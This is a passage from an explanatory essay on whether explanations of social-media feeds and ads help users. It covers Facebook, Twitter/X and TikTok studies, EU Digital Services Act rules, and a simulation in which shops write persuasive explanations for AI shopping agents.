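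Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, checked Facebook's explanations of ads more directly. They bought ads themselves and compared the audience they had requested with what Facebook told the people who saw the ads. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading, according to a summary by the campaign group Privacy International. Quartz reported that one explanation gave the user's location as a possible reason even though the researchers had not specified any location.

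An incomplete explanation can hide the reason that matters most. Suppose a lender aims an ad at people who like cooking and have recently searched for help with debt. If the platform tells them only that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in cooking, the explanation is true but leaves out the fact that would make them wary of the loan. Facebook told Quartz that, when it reviews ads before publication, it tries to catch advertisers who disguise their targeting.

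Restrictions on tracking, such as Apple's on iPhones, have limited the data that Meta can use directly, and Meta's AI systems, rather than advertisers, increasingly determine who sees an ad. Even a complete list of an advertiser's criteria would therefore explain less about why someone saw an ad than it would have in 2018.

### Understanding the feed without being able to judge it

Even accurate explanations of how a feed works may not help people judge what is in it. In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) tested different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. All the explanations made participants more aware of how the system works and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the system's output was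 correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent.

This fits the online mushroom study, in which teaching people how the AI worked in general did not significantly improve their decisions about particular mushrooms. Knowing that Facebook favours posts from close friends may help someone decide how much to rely on the feed, but not whether the next post is worth reading.

"Correct" also has no clear meaning for a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, last updated in June 2026, lists predictions of how long someone will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it or click to dismiss it. All of these predictions could be accurate for a post that the person later wishes they hadn't seen.

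### When the prediction is right and the recommendation is wrong

The best evidence that this happens comes from Twitter, now called X. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

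| Compared with the latest tweets from followed accounts | Difference for Twitter's ranking (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users want to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |

People only slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for them to those in their chronological feed, and they liked its political picks less than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated higher than a chronological one about 52% of the time overall and 45% of the time for political tweets. These percentages are rough because the real ratings had only three levels. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, which was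 good at predicting what would hold their attention, though that was often not what they said they wanted.

Stated preferences aren't always the best guide either. Someone may tell a researcher that they want fewer celebrity stories and still be glad to read them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by stated preference, the new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. A user might endorse that feed and be less well informed. The study also covered only a single moment for each user, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general.

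In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 715 American users of X, recruited in autumn 2024, instead of asking them about individual posts. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, such as caring, tradition or achievement. They compared each person's ranking of these values with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts the person followed. The average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But the correlation with the values that the algorithm made more prominent was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to promote values that people ranked lower.

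The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are part of the cause. People mostly like and repost what agrees with their values, but they often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

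Only about 65 of the 961 actions that Epstein and colleagues recorded (6.8%) were replies. But a reply has 27 times the weight of a like, so if all the other actions had been likes, replies would still have carried about two-thirds of the total weight (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93 for the likes). Someone who argues with one insulting post a day could therefore get many more insulting posts. This explanation is plausible but rests on few data, and the researchers say it still needs an experimental test.

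### Why "you watched similar videos" doesn't reveal the mistake

A faithful explanation can hide this kind of mistake. Suppose someone tends to watch clips of road accidents to the end and feels worse afterwards. They also enjoy cooking videos but often stop once they have the recipe.

| | Road accident clip | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance they watch to the end | 80% | 40% |
| Chance they are glad they watched | 20% | 75% |
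| "You watched similar videos" | True | True |

A system that ranks videos by how likely the user is to finish them will put the accident clip first, and its prediction will be accurate. If it explains that the user watched similar videos, the explanation will be faithful, and the user can confirm it in their viewing history. But the same explanation is equally true of the cooking video, so it doesn't help the user choose between them. It may even make the clip look better, because people naturally take "you watched this" to mean "you liked this".

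A more useful reason would include what the user thought afterwards, such as "You usually finish videos like this, but you were glad you watched only one in five." The platform has to ask users what they thought before it can write that. YouTube already surveys viewers about videos they have watched, to train its system on satisfaction as well as watch time. Far fewer people answer surveys than click and scroll, so for most users the platform would have to predict the answer from those given by people with similar histories.

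A platform that can predict which clips a user will regret watching could rank them lower, which would help more people than an explanation that few of them open. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already include predicted survey answers in their rankings to some extent, and that doing so can make users more likely to return. An explanation would still be useful when the prediction is uncertain, or when the user has a reason to watch that the system doesn't know about, such as a driving instructor who may want to see a clip of an accident.

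### Telling the system what to change

Controls such as Instagram's topic list also let people say what they want on reflection. A user who would never search for accident clips may be surprised to find "car crashes" among their interests and remove it. Removing it corrects future recommendations, whereas most explanations help only with the item on the screen.

How well this works depends on what the platform does with the request. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, tested TikTok's controls and found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective way to remove an unwanted topic. But the option is hard to find in the interface, and once accounts stopped using it, the topic often came to dominate their feeds again. Facebook's page similarly describes the effect of "Show more" and "Show less" as temporary. Guo and Wei found that only 9% of the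 messages they recorded told users how far or how long a control would apply.

When a topic returns after a user asked to see less of it, the user may conclude that they secretly like it, when the effect of their request has worn off. An explanation could prevent this by mentioning the request: "You asked for fewer of these in March, but you have watched four since." The user could then decide whether the request or the four videos better reflects what they want.

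### Testing explanations on a live platform

Mousavi, Andreou and their colleagues tested whether explanations were accurate, but not whether they helped anyone choose better. Milli and colleagues measured what people thought of the posts they saw, but they compared rankings rather than explanations.

In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), participants spent two months using a feed ranked in one of three ways: by predicted engagement, by time, or by a method that reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. The researchers combined an analysis of about 20 million posts with weekly surveys of participants about their experience. The third ranking reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

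The same design could keep the ranking fixed and vary the explanation. Some participants would see "You watched similar videos", others would see how often they had been glad to watch such videos, and the rest would see no explanation. Each person would then watch and rate a random sample of the videos they had been shown, including some they had skipped. This is feasible when a video lasts thirty seconds.

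### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They have to include the criteria that matter most in deciding what users see and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms that offer several ways of ranking must also let users switch between them easily, from the part of the screen where the ranked items appear. Small companies are exempt.

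Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict what a person will like or do. A feed of the latest posts from followed accounts is a common way to comply.

Neither article requires platforms to give a reason for each recommendation, or addresses whether users choose better. A platform that ranks by predicted viewing time can satisfy Article 27 by saying so in its terms, which hardly anyone reads. The alternative feed gives people a real choice, but Milli's results suggest it would have both benefits and drawbacks. The average user liked the chronological tweets slightly less overall but preferred the chronological feed's political tweets.

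Articles 34 and 35 of the Act come closer to addressing outcomes. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to users' wellbeing, and they list changing the recommender system as one remedy. In February 2026, the European Commission relied on these duties when it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommendations and features such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

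Enforcement of the rules on feeds has mostly concerned users' freedom to switch between them. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. The apps had been switching them back to the personalised feed, for example when they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought the case, and Meta appealed. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of ads and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern how X explains its feed.

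### Chatbots and shopping agents

On a traditional shopping site, people see a ranked list and can ignore the reasons next to it. A chatbot recommends a product and gives reasons for it in the same paragraph, so shoppers have to read the reasons to learn the options, and they may see only one or two products. But they can also ask what is wrong with a recommended tent, or which tent the chatbot would suggest for a wet climate, and get a comparison that a label in a ranked list can't provide.

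Whether shoppers get a fair answer from a chatbot depends partly on who wrote the material it works from. A shopping agent is software that searches several shops on the user's behalf, and each shop can supply its own reasons for buying its product. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market with musical instruments, video games and sports equipment from Amazon. In each round, an agent passed a shopper's request to six platforms. Each platform proposed one product with an explanation, the agent ranked the best three, and the shopper bought one or none.

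Two platforms wrote strict explanations that emphasised evidence and limitations, two weighed benefits against drawbacks, and two wrote confident, mostly positive explanations. The positive platforms could play down a product's faults but not invent features. They supplied a third of the proposals and won 73–78% of the top places, so each was about six times as likely to come first as any of the other four.

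The researchers then let the agent record whether each platform's earlier claims had proved true after the shopper bought something. A platform could lose credit if the shopper ran into a fault it had hidden, but not one it had admitted. The positive platforms' share of the top places fell to 36–41%, only a little more than their share of the proposals. Shoppers also became 5.8 percentage points more likely to buy the target product, which a real Amazon customer with the same history had bought and rated at least four stars.

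Language models played every part in this experiment, including the shopper who bought the product and wrote the review. The result for the top places in the ranking is more convincing, because a language model would also do the ranking in a real shopping agent. It is less certain how real people would choose from the agent's list. The target product is also only one good choice, so a shopper who bought something else may have done just as well.

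Hong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rahman and colleagues in which persuasive wording made human participants more likely to choose options that were worse for them. In the simulation, when all six platforms used positive wording, shoppers almost always bought something, about 10 percentage points more often than when all six were strict. Some of the extra purchases may have been mistakes.

Agents do have one clear advantage over a single shop's recommender: they can find a better product on another platform. When the agent asked all six platforms, the target was among the proposals in nearly nine-tenths of rounds, compared with about a fifth when the shopper went to one platform at random. The gap is this large mainly because of the set-up, in which most products were available on only one platform and the shopper had no idea which to visit, whereas real shoppers know to look for a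 guitar in a music shop.

The agent's record of past claims takes time to build. In the simulation, it covered only one shopper's purchases, and the agent updated it only for the platform that made the sale. It would work best for things people buy often, such as coffee. Someone who buys a tent once in ten years would give their agent almost no data. Agents could get more by sharing their records, but shops would then have a strong incentive to plant false ones.
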